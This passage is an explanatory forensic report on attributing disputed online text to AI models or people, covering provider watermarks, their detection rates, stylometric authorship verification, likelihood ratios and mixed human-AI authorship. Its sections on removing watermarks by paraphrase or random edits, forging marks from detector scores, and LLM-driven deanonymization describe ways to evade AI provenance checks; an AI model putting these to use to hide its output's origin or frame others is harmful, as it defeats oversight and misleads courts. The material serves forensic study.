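In both schemes, detecting a mark requires the key used to make it, so providers usually keep their keys secret. Anthropic uses a variant of SynthID-Text. According to the early December 2026 version of its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company offers detection only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some business customers. An expert working for a private litigant may therefore need a court order.

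Anthropic's watermark is meant to identify only the provider. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026), the key contains no information about a user, organisation or conversation. The watermark also appears in text from Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it does not identify the deployment.

Outsiders cannot confirm whether a provider's watermark also identifies the customer. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider that gave each customer a different key could identify the customer by checking which key fits, without adding anything to the text. Other watermarking schemes can embed a short message, such as a model version or an account number. In a lawsuit, a party could ask the provider to disclose how many keys it uses and how it assigns them.

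It is less clear whether the mark can distinguish between Claude models. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for the watermark without a key by asking models to repeat a phrase ending in digits and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should make models choose certain fruits more often after certain digits, whatever the rest of the phrase.

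Ten early versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. Desyatirikov showed that this could happen if the software counts text in the prompt as already used. It would then leave the next word unmarked whenever the model copies that text, and those were the words the tests checked. A redesigned test found that how often Fable chose its most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit. The variation was 12 points on Sonnet 5 and 7 points on Haiku 4.5, both unmarked at the time.

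That result was still inconclusive under the plan fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points. The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic began listing Sonnet 5 as marked. Sonnet's variation on the same prompts rose from 12 to 47 points, in nearly the same pattern as Fable's. This suggests that several Claude models share keys, in which case the mark can't be used to tell them apart. Haiku 4.5, also listed as marked by then, showed no clear change.

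A test like this can at most show that a model marks its output. It cannot check a disputed post, and because it failed with Fable and Haiku, a negative result does not prove that a model does not mark its output.

Invisible characters are separate from Anthropic's watermark, which adds none. Users found some in ChatGPT's output in 2025, and OpenAI called them a by-product of training. Such characters may be a clue to how a text was produced, but anyone can paste them in.

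### How often detectors miss a mark

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether watermark evidence would be good enough for a court. They tested KGW, the open-source SynthID-Text and Unigram, a relative of KGW that uses one green list throughout. For each method, they generated 30 watermarked texts from 15 prompts. They then had a small language model paraphrase the texts repeatedly, and kept only versions close to the original in meaning.

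| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected before any change | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| False-negative rate before any change | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| False positives on paraphrased human texts | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Forensic Readiness Score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

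The detection rates are low largely because the texts were only 50 tokens long. With γ at 0.25, half the tokens in a text that short must be green for z to reach 4. All 24 of the SynthID texts counted as misses scored in a narrow band where the detector returns "uncertain" rather than "unmarked". Moving the SynthID threshold by 10% in either direction changed 93.6% of the verdicts, and paraphrasing raised the score in 18.6% of runs.

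The removal figures come from very few original texts. The 100 KGW paraphrases came from nine originals, the 41 Unigram paraphrases from five and the 59 SynthID paraphrases from six. If each original counts as one observation, the results are compatible with true removal rates as low as 72% for KGW and 55% for Unigram. The models were also small, with 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Google's own system may do better than the open-source copy of SynthID-Text.

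The Forensic Readiness Score gives up to five points for each of 12 criteria, such as repeatability, peer review and a known error rate. A method must also meet three minimum requirements. Unigram scored exactly the 40 points needed for "conditionally forensic ready", even though its detector missed 25 of the 30 watermarked texts. Tamim and Khan rightly treat this as a flaw in points systems, since good documentation cannot make up for a detector that rarely works. They also judged that each method satisfied at most two of the five Daubert factors.

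*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind the TOEFL study) reports a much larger test, WaterPark, with far better detection on unaltered text. The test applied 12 kinds of alteration to watermarked text. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote conclusions to academic papers, the SynthID detector, at a 1% false positive rate, identified 99.8% of unaltered texts, 49.8% after a moderate paraphrase, and 23.2% after translation into French and back. Typing errors alone reduced detection to 32.1%.

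Mixing watermarked text with other writing also weakened the signal. The detector found 82.9% of texts when one watermarked passage made up a quarter of the length, but only 3.9% when it made up a tenth. An examiner who tested the whole of a long wiki page would therefore probably miss a watermarked sentence added by an agent. The page's edit history can help isolate the agent's addition.

The detection rate for clean text ranges from 20% to 99.8% across versions of one published method, so an examiner needs the rate for the provider's own detector on comparable texts. Nemecek and colleagues note that no provider has published how it calibrated its detector. A court could order the provider to run its detector on control texts and report the scores as well as the verdicts.

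### Can someone always remove a watermark?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that no watermark can survive an attacker who repeatedly makes small random changes to the text and keeps those that do not make it worse, even if the attacker does not know the key or the watermarking scheme. After enough changes, the text should be no more likely to carry the mark than any other good answer to the same prompt.

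The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt. It also assumes that the changes have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and lead quickly from one good answer to any other, a property mathematicians call rapid mixing. In tests on three watermarking schemes, the attack reduced KGW's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better.

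*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. In all 4,555 trials, language models could still tell which of two starting texts an altered version came from, even after hundreds of changes. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. Attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and in about 10% once human reviewers excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

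The tracing result is weaker evidence against removal than it seems, because a text can lose every sign of the watermark and still be easy to trace by the subject and structure it shares with its original. The low removal rates are more persuasive, but they apply only to this kind of attack. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing by another model removed between 70% and 95% of watermarks from texts averaging 360 tokens, while changing a tenth of the words removed only 1.5% to 34%.

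For a disputed post, these removal rates matter more than the theorem. The attack in the theorem may produce a different essay of equal quality, but someone who wants to publish a particular accusation needs to keep its meaning, and an ordinary paraphrase does that. A person who plans ahead can also avoid the watermark by using an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the software that would add it.

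### Forged and inherited marks

A forged mark can lead a court to blame an innocent provider, so it is more dangerous there than a missing one. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) warns that forgery matters most when people use detection to attribute a text to a model.

Changing a few words can reverse the meaning of a watermarked text while leaving most of the watermark intact. Milis and colleagues give the example of inserting a name into a defamatory sentence. The detector would correctly attribute most of the wording to the provider's model, even though the libel came from a person. An examiner should look for an earlier version of the text and, if the detector can score individual tokens, check whether the disputed words carry any of the watermark, although a few words can never give a strong result by themselves.

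Attackers can also forge a mark on text that the model never wrote. The risk depends heavily on what they can learn from the detector. When Milis and colleagues gave an attacker each token's score, the attacker forged KGW marks on up to 79% of texts. With only a yes-or-no answer, the attacker succeeded on about 1% of texts or fewer. Forging a mark after learning it from a large collection of marked texts worked on most texts when the mark depended on the previous two tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on the previous three.

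Milis and colleagues propose that a provider use two keys and publish a detector for only one. Forgers who exploit the public detector raise the public score but not the private one, and the provider can test for the imbalance. But forgers who knew of this second test and could see token scores still got up to 45% of their texts past both checks.

A model can also inherit a watermark by training on another model's watermarked output. *DITTO* (2025) reports that this can reproduce both KGW and SynthID watermarks well enough to fool a detector. Kimi K3 writes like Claude but cannot have inherited Claude's watermark, because it came out before Anthropic started watermarking in August 2026. A later model trained on watermarked Claude text might have both the style and the watermark. Both would then come from the same training data, so they would not be independent evidence that Claude wrote a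 text.

Quotation has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If one agent copies a marked paragraph from another's message, its post will carry the mark whatever model it runs on. The agents on the German wiki copied from one another often enough that this is a serious possibility in similar cases. The examiner should test each post with and without quoted passages and report both results.

### Signed files and signed requests

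Content credentials are signed records that accompany a file and follow an industry standard called C2PA. The software that makes the file records details such as the tool and the time, computes a hash of the content, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the file has been changed, it no longer matches the signed hash. Anthropic attaches credentials to supported files that Claude generates or processes, and offers a free tool for checking them that people can use without special access.

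Credentials are of little use for an ordinary text post. A wiki's edit form accepts only text, so there is no file to carry the signed record, and Milis and colleagues write that C2PA does not apply to plain text. Software could hide a signed record in invisible characters, but many sites strip those out. If an agent also uploaded a chart, the examiner should check the original file, because a screenshot or converted copy loses the credential.

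A signature can also come from the publisher. A news site that signs an article vouches that it published those exact words. This helps to show that a saved copy is genuine, but it is not evidence of who or what wrote the article.

An agent can identify itself to a website by signing its requests, as ChatGPT agent does. The agent's software uses the provider's private key to sign parts of each request, usually including the site's name and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key from an address that the provider controls and checks the signature. A valid signature is strong evidence that the request came from the provider's system.

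The signature covers the text only if the software included the text in what it signed. RFC 9421, the internet standard for signed requests, lets the sender do this by signing a hash of the message body. Without that hash, the signature proves only that the agent sent a request, and the site's own records must link the request to the post. The website also has to keep the signature, the signed parts of the request and the public key, which providers replace from time to time. Ordinary server logs often omit this information.

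The lack of a signature on a request is almost no help in identifying its sender. Many agents don't sign their requests, and an agent that usually does might reach the same site through a different tool that doesn't.

### What the law requires and who marks text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026). The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether a company must mark what its internal test agents post.

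The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the accompanying code as voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits signatories to provide a means of detection. However, Nemecek and colleagues point out that each provider uses its own scheme and keys. An examiner with no particular provider in mind would have to ask each one separately.

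According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Article 50 also requires whoever publishes text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. This does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote an article.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect in the same week. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The marking requirement does not cover plain text, although Tamim and Khan treat the law as a mandate for marking text.

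By December 2026, Anthropic listed worldwide text watermarks for all 19 Claude models in its table. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness, which an agent's operator can often do. Google has watermarked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced watermarks for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, but a month later TIMEWELL could not confirm that they had reached users.

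The examiner needs to know which models the provider was marking on the day of the post. Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. Archived copies of the pages where the provider lists this belong in the case file.

### Finding a mark and finding none

An examiner can use the published tests of SynthID-Text to calculate likelihood ratios comparing the claim that a watermarked model wrote a text with the alternative that the writer had no access to the watermark key.

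| Test of open SynthID-Text | Marked texts detected | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamim and Khan, 50 tokens | 20% | 4 | 0.85 |
| Nemecek and colleagues, 200 tokens | 39% | 39 | 0.62 |
| Nemecek and colleagues, 400 tokens | 56% to 59% | 56 to 59 | 0.41 to 0.44 |
| WaterPark, unaltered | 99.8% | 100 | 0.002 |
| WaterPark, moderate paraphrase | 49.8% | 50 | 0.51 |
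| WaterPark, translated and back | 23.2% | 23 | 0.78 |

Finding a watermark can provide strong evidence even where style provides almost none. For distinguishing Claude from Kimi K3, style gave a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, whereas a watermark detected in 400 tokens of text would give a ratio above 50. A stricter detection threshold could raise the ratio further if the text were long enough.

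A watermark supports the claim that the provider's model processed the text, but Anthropic warns that its mark cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. Suppose that Claude has reworked 2% of the human posts on a forum so thoroughly that they carry as strong a mark as its own posts. The likelihood ratio for Claude rather than a person having composed a marked post is then at most 50, however rare false positives are. The mark also does not help to identify the operator, since a hoaxer who wants to blame someone else's Claude agents can use Claude too.

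Finding no mark is strong evidence that the suspected model didn't write the text only if the model was definitely marking its output and the text is long, varied and unaltered. If only half of a provider's output carried the mark, the likelihood ratio for finding no mark at 400 tokens would rise from about 0.43 to about 0.72. The agents on the German wiki stopped posting in early July, three months before OpenAI announced a text watermark, so the ratio for their posts would be 1, and the absence of a watermark could not help to decide whether OpenAI's models wrote them.

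## Comparing the text with a person's known writing

A watermark or a model's typical style can link a post to a provider, but not to a person. If investigators suspect that a particular person wrote the post, or the instructions behind it, an examiner can compare the text with that person's known writing. Researchers call this authorship verification, which means testing whether two texts have the same author.

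The examiner has to choose which text to test, the post or the instructions given to the agent. If a suspect typed a finished paragraph and told an agent to publish it, the post should show the suspect's writing habits. If the suspect only told the agent what to argue, the wording is mostly the model's, and a poor match with the suspect's emails is not evidence of innocence. In that case, the examiner should test the instructions, if a provider's transcript includes them.

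### The habits that stylometry measures

Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, relies mostly on small, very common features. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" hold sentences together and have little to do with the topic. Sequences of two to five characters capture spelling, word endings and spacing. Examiners also count punctuation marks and patterns in how the writer combines nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

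The usual reason for preferring such features, which Mikros gives, is that people choose very common words without thinking and so find it hard to change them on purpose. Topic words are riskier evidence because two strangers who post about the same crime statistics will share many nouns, and a method that counts nouns may attribute their posts to one person.

Features that look neutral can also reflect a text's topic. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* that the character sequence "f th" occurs in "if the" but also in "grief therapy".

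A single writing habit seldom identifies an author, but a combination can. In the Unabomber case, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate" and "presumably", together linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writings.

### Delta, LambdaG and embeddings

Burrows's Delta, published in 2002, compares how often two texts use the commonest words. For each word, the examiner computes a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the text's frequency differs from the average in a collection of texts. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores:

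Delta = average over words of |z in the disputed text − z in the known text|.

Suppose "of" makes up 3% of an average text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If it makes up 2.5% of the disputed text and 2% of the known one, the z-scores are −1 and −2, and the gap is 1. Suppose "but" averages 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and makes up 0.7% of the disputed text and 0.6% of the known one. The z-scores are 2 and 1, so the gap is again 1, although the raw difference is only a fifth as large. Without z-scores, the few most common words would determine the result.

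Delta is good at ranking candidate authors, but a ranking alone doesn't show whether the real author is among them.

LambdaG, the method that Nini and colleagues developed, compares the suspect's grammar with other people's:

1. Software replaces topic words with labels, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".
2. It trains a small language model on the suspect's known sentences.
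3. It trains up to 100 comparison models, each on the same number of sentences drawn at random from other writers.
4. It goes through the disputed text and compares the probability of each token under the suspect's model with its probability under the comparison models.

The score is the total of these comparisons:

score = sum over tokens of the average of log (probability under the suspect's model ÷ probability under a comparison model).

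If "over" is twice as probable after "the N V" in the suspect's grammar as in everyone else's, each "over" in that position adds log 2 to the score. An expert can therefore show a court which words and sentences produced the result.

Neural embeddings are harder to explain. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, as the classifiers that identify models do, but it learns to group texts by author. Two texts are usually compared by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Nobody can easily say which writing habits the numbers represent, and some may represent the topic.

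Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG against seven other methods on 12 collections of English texts. In each collection, half the pairs of texts had the same author. LambdaG was the most accurate on seven collections, and its accuracy ranged from 70.5% on newspaper articles to 95.5% on chat logs. LUAR, an embedding method tested with topic words left in, did better on the newspaper articles, at 81.2%. But on a forum collection in which each author wrote about different topics, LUAR's accuracy fell to 61.4%, compared with 87.3% for LambdaG. An examiner should be wary of methods that use topic words when the suspect's known writing and the disputed post are about the same subject.

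### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A similarity score of 0.65 means nothing to a court by itself. The examiner has to find out how often pairs of texts get such a score when the same person wrote both and when different people did. To do this, the examiner scores many comparable pairs of known authorship, fits one curve to the same-author scores and another to the different-author scores, and divides the height of the first curve at 0.65 by the height of the second at the same point.

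In an invented example, both sets of scores follow bell curves. Same-author pairs average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and different-author pairs average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Case score | Height of same-author curve | Height of different-author curve | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 0.07 |
| 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | 3.52 | 0.66 | 5.3 |
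| 0.75 | 3.52 | 0.17 | 20 |

A score of 0.55 is weak evidence that different people wrote the two texts, although "55% similar" might suggest the opposite to a jury. A score of 0.65 is evidence that the same person wrote both. But if the suspect was one of 100 people who, before the comparison, were equally likely to have written the post, that score raises the probability that the suspect wrote it from 1% to only about 5%.

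In practice, most examiners use logistic regression, which skips the curves and fits a straight line:

log likelihood ratio = α + β × score.

The choice of pairs affects this step, which is called calibration. To build the different-author pairs, an examiner can match either the disputed text or the suspect's writing with other people's writing. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, note that the two methods can give systematically different likelihood ratios and that research has not settled which is better for texts. The examiner should fix this choice in advance too.

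LambdaG's score already has the form of a log likelihood ratio, but it needs calibration too. LambdaG treats every token as independent evidence, so a habit that recurs twenty times counts twenty times. A score of 4 would mean odds of 10,000 to 1, but many raw scores were between 50 and 100, and the highest was over 3,300.

Barlow and colleagues propose a shortcut, the Hapax Correction, which multiplies the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the masked text. If 50 of 500 tokens occur only once, a score of 20 becomes 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 100. The correction did better than logistic regression in about 45% of tests. It needs no calibration texts, so it is useful when comparable texts are rare, but the researchers cannot yet prove why it works, and they tested it only on English. An examiner would still have to check it on texts like those in the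 case.

### Penalising misleading ratios

The usual check is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. The examiner runs the whole procedure on pairs of known authorship that played no part in building it, and calculates

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs],

where LR is the likelihood ratio for each pair. A perfect system would score 0. A system that always reported a ratio of 1 would score exactly 1, and one that scores above 1 is worse than no evidence.

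The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy counts all errors equally. If one person wrote both texts, the penalty is 0.014 for a ratio of 100 and 6.66 for a ratio of 1/100. One such error therefore adds as much penalty as about 460 correct results of the same strength.

Before calibration, LambdaG's Cllr was above 1 on all 12 collections and reached 18 on academic papers. Calibration lowered it to between 0.25 and 0.89. The uncalibrated scores ranked the pairs well, so a researcher who looked only at rankings would not have noticed that the scores greatly overstated the strength of the evidence.

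There is no agreed threshold below which a Cllr is good enough for court. Cllr is also an average over many pairs, so a low value does not guarantee that the likelihood ratio in a particular case is right.

### Fusing several systems

Different features capture different habits, so an examiner may want to use several. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count shared information more than once. Fusion avoids this by combining the systems' scores in one logistic regression, which gives each score its own weight. The weights are fitted to pairs of texts whose authorship is known, so they account for overlap between the scores.

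In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues tested this on 2,287 bloggers. They took two posts by each, from 2008 and 2009, and cut them to about 1,000 characters, perhaps 400 to 500 words in English. They used different bloggers for training, calibration and testing.

| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.388 |
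| Pairs of adjacent characters | 0.471 |
| Character embeddings | 0.540 |
| Pairs of parts of speech | 0.542 |
| Function words | 0.630 |
| Commas and the character before them | 0.814 |
| Types of script and punctuation | 0.841 |
| Best fusion, of five systems | 0.325 |

The best fusion left out function words and parts of speech, and included the two weakest systems. Japanese has no strict rules for commas, and writers can often choose between scripts for the same word, so these two systems probably added information that the others lacked. Most of the gain came from combining two systems, word embeddings and character pairs, which scored 0.346. Using all seven gave 0.329, slightly worse than using five.

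The fused system's errors were fairly mild. When the texts came from two different writers, its most misleading ratio was about 65 in favour of one author. When they came from a single writer, it was about 250 in favour of two. But its largest correct ratio was about 10²⁸, which Ghatpande and colleagues call implausible because it exceeds typical values for DNA. As with detectors, the size of the test limits the ratio an examiner can report, and a test of 2,287 writers is too small to support a ratio anywhere near 10²⁸.

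### Short texts, other genres and old samples

The Japanese study compared blog posts of equal length from the same year. Texts in online cases are usually harder to compare. Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG on text messages, with 100 to 500 tokens of known and disputed writing. With only 100 tokens of known writing, all three ways of converting its scores had a Cllr above 0.9, so the evidence was nearly worthless. Results were much better with at least 200 tokens of each. On emails, with 9,500 tokens of each, the Hapax Correction had a Cllr of 0.05.

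An investigator can often collect enough of a suspect's known writing, so the limit is usually the length of the disputed text. A 15-token note on the German wiki is far shorter than any text in these tests.

Some published error rates for very short texts make the methods look more accurate than they are. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages. On texts of ten tokens or fewer, the best model had an equal error rate of 10.4%, meaning it wrongly accepted 10.4% of different-author pairs and wrongly rejected the same share of same-author pairs. Above 500 tokens, the rate was 4.8%. But the different-author pairs were drawn from one pool of all the languages and genres, and almost any method can distinguish a Korean review from a Russian novel. It would be much harder to distinguish two German programmers writing about the same software.

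Genre also changes how people write. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected forum posts, reviews and stories by the same authors from a German fan-fiction site, and trained language models to verify authorship. They tested the models on equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs and scored them with F1. Always answering "same author" would score 0.67, so scores near that level may be little evidence that a model can verify authorship.

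A model trained and tested on reviews scored 0.89. Training it on stories or forum posts instead lowered its score by about 0.2. Training on a mixture of genres raised the score for comparing a review with a forum post to 0.77, close to the score for comparing two forum posts.

Comparisons are also less accurate when the texts were written years apart. F1 was 0.90 for reviews written within a year of each other, but 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. For stories and forum posts, it fell by only about 0.08 over the same period. An examiner should therefore collect known writing from close to the date of the disputed post, even if a larger archive of older texts is available.

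The texts by LambdaG's comparison writers should also be in the same genre as the text being tested. When Nini and colleagues compared chat logs against academic papers instead of other chats, accuracy fell by 0.27. But no genre mismatch pushed the calibrated Cllr above 1, so the method became uninformative rather than misleading.

None of these collections consists of instructions to an AI model. Chat logs are perhaps the closest, and LambdaG did best on those, but a person may write to a chatbot quite differently than to a friend. The examiner would need a test on real prompts written by known people.

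### Searching for a suspect

When there is no suspect, investigators can search for one, and language models have made this far cheaper. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an agent with web search a description of each user. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

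The researchers also built a pipeline that starts from a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarises each account, an embedding search produces a shortlist, and stronger models pick a match and assign it a confidence level. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Recall for matching people across Reddit's film forums was only 2.8% at the same precision.

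These users were probably easier to find than most, since they had linked their own accounts. They also all had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. But that estimate relies on a test of only about 5,000 people without a match, which produced no false matches. By the usual rule of thumb for a test with no errors, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

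The system relies mainly on what people reveal, such as jobs, places and interests, and much less on how they write. It is good at producing leads but poor at proving authorship, because someone else in the same small field may have the same interests, and an agent's post may contain personal details the agent found online.

Finding a likely author and proving authorship also need different tools. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model that was best at finding authors put a text by the right person in its top five for only 25.8% of queries, and a different model was best at judging whether two texts had the same author. That second model had an equal error rate of 7.6%, so an investigator who used it to search the benchmark's 21,808 candidate texts would wrongly accept about 1,650 of them.

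A search also biases the comparison that follows, because it picks out people who resemble the author whether or not they wrote the text. An examiner who then tests the suspect against random writers will exaggerate the evidence. The examiner should include the runners-up from the same search among the comparison writers, and should mask topic words so that the shared interests that produced the lead are not counted again as similarities in style.

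Searching for one author can harm people who have nothing to do with the case. An investigator may have to profile thousands of accounts, including those of whistleblowers, activists and abuse survivors who depend on not being found. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and exact prompts for this reason. Investigators should first narrow the pool with logs and other records, search only as widely as the case justifies, and keep the names of rejected candidates out of the report.

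### Is personal style stable enough?

Critics object that nobody has proved that each person has a unique and stable style. Kiefer and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and call the comparison with a fingerprint misleading because style varies with audience, medium and age. Nini and colleagues theorize that people's styles still differ because repetition makes different word sequences automatic for each person, so one academic habitually writes "it is known that" and another "it is well established that".

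A likelihood ratio requires only that one person's texts tend to resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, not that each person's style is unique. Tests on known authors can measure the difference. Across the three genres on the German site, 80% of some 4,000 features varied less within an author than between authors. For reviews and stories alone, the share was only 48%, so the result depends on which genres are compared. These figures are also averages over many writers, and a particular suspect's writing may vary more than most. With enough known writing, the examiner can check this by comparing the suspect's texts with one another.

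The objection that people now write with AI help is harder to answer. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent fall in performance on texts from 2023 to 2025, and forum posts from those years gave the best results of any period. But they did not know which texts involved AI, and fan-fiction writers tend to dislike it, so there may have been little AI use in the texts. They also cite Richburg and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that AI help makes different authors' writing more alike, which would increase false matches. The Japanese blog posts date from long before chatbots, so their error rates do not cover a suspect who edits every email with a chatbot.

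If the suspect uses a chatbot, a match between the emails and the post may come from the chatbot's style. The examiner should look for known writing from before the suspect started using AI, or messages typed where no assistant was available. The examiner should also add AI-polished texts by other people to the different-author pairs. If those pairs score as high as the emails and the post do, the match is not evidence against the suspect.

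## Separating the human's part from the agent's

A person and a model can both contribute to a text in ways other than a chatbot polishing a suspect's emails. For a post attributed to an agent, an examiner should consider four situations that can produce similar wording but leave the person with very different amounts of responsibility.

| Situation | What the wording can reveal | What could settle it |
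|---|---|---|
| A person edits a model's text | Often that both contributed, less often who wrote first | Saved drafts and version history |
| A model polishes a person's draft | The same | The draft and the provider's transcript |
| A person tells an agent in detail what to write | Usually only that a model chose the words | The messages and instructions sent to the agent |
| A person poses as an agent | Human authorship if the person typed the post, but not if they pasted in a chatbot's answer | Account, device and server records |

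Records can leave gaps too. In the Iranian operation, OpenAI could see that ChatGPT had revised the articles but not who had written the drafts.

### Finding the boundary between two writers

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. In heterogeneous text, a person wrote some passages and a model wrote others, so each word has one author. In homogeneous text, the person or the model has reworked the other's sentences, and both have contributed to nearly every line.

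A text has a boundary to find only if the human and the agent wrote separate passages. Software can score each sentence for signs of machine writing and look for where the scores change. Suppose six sentences score 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Fitting one average to all six gives a total squared error of 0.58. Fitting one average to the first three and another to the last three reduces it to 0.04. PELT, a standard algorithm for finding such changes, adds a boundary when the improvement, here 0.54, exceeds a penalty that the examiner sets. If the penalty is too low, PELT adds boundaries that reflect only noise, and if it is too high, PELT misses short insertions.

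In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the change-point detection algorithm PELT to look for breaks in the style of academic preprints. Machine-written passages pasted into a person's paper should cause such breaks, whereas a model that edits the whole paper should not. They concluded that researchers had mostly used models as editors. But a paper written entirely by a model would also have a consistent style, so the lack of breaks does not by itself show that a person wrote the first draft.

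The largest recent test of mixed authorship comes from PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) reports results for 21 detectors that sorted texts into six classes, including machine text that a person had edited and texts with both human and machine passages. The data contained over half a million examples. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.48 for the best baseline, and is far too unreliable for use in court. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) covers only whether a person or a machine wrote each text, so it provides no newer figure for mixed authorship.

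### Estimating how much a model edited

Newer detectors estimate how heavily a model has edited homogeneous text. To build EditLens, Thai and colleagues had three models edit human-written texts from before 2022, using a pool of 303 instructions such as "Fix any mistakes". They measured how much each edited version differed from its original, mainly by the cosine distance between the two texts' embeddings. Then they trained a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone, since an examiner seldom has the original.

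Using its score to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, EditLens was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram. AI-edited text was the hardest class, with an F1 of 0.87. The average F1 for the three classes fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, a genre left out of the training data, and to 0.85 on texts from an unfamiliar model. Three of the study's four researchers worked for Pangram's maker.

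Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), an outside team, have since tested EditLens on 273,420 edited versions of about 1,000 human texts. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, they report that it caught 91% of the edited texts at a 5% false-positive rate, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 18 for AI editing over purely human writing. However, they took their editing instructions from Thai and colleagues' list, which may have made the test easier for EditLens.

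The same study compared EditLens with a simple classifier that used 14 measures of style, such as vocabulary variety and sentence length. The figures below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Human or AI-edited? | AI-edited or AI-generated? |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens, larger version | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Style measures | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.94 | 0.99 |

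The style measures did well on the second question because editing and generation change a text differently. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text. Editing hardly changed how varied the vocabulary was, and mainly lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. Edited text is therefore not halfway between human and machine text, and a detector trained only on wholly generated text may miss it. The three editing models also differed from one another, so these patterns may not hold for other models.

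Disputes are often about particular words. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that estimates whether a model changed each word in a text. Its AUROC was 0.885, which means that if an examiner picked one edited and one unedited word at random, the detector would give the unedited word the higher score more than one time in ten. It can suggest which sentences to examine, but it is not accurate enough to support telling a jury that a model supplied a particular word, such as "fraud".

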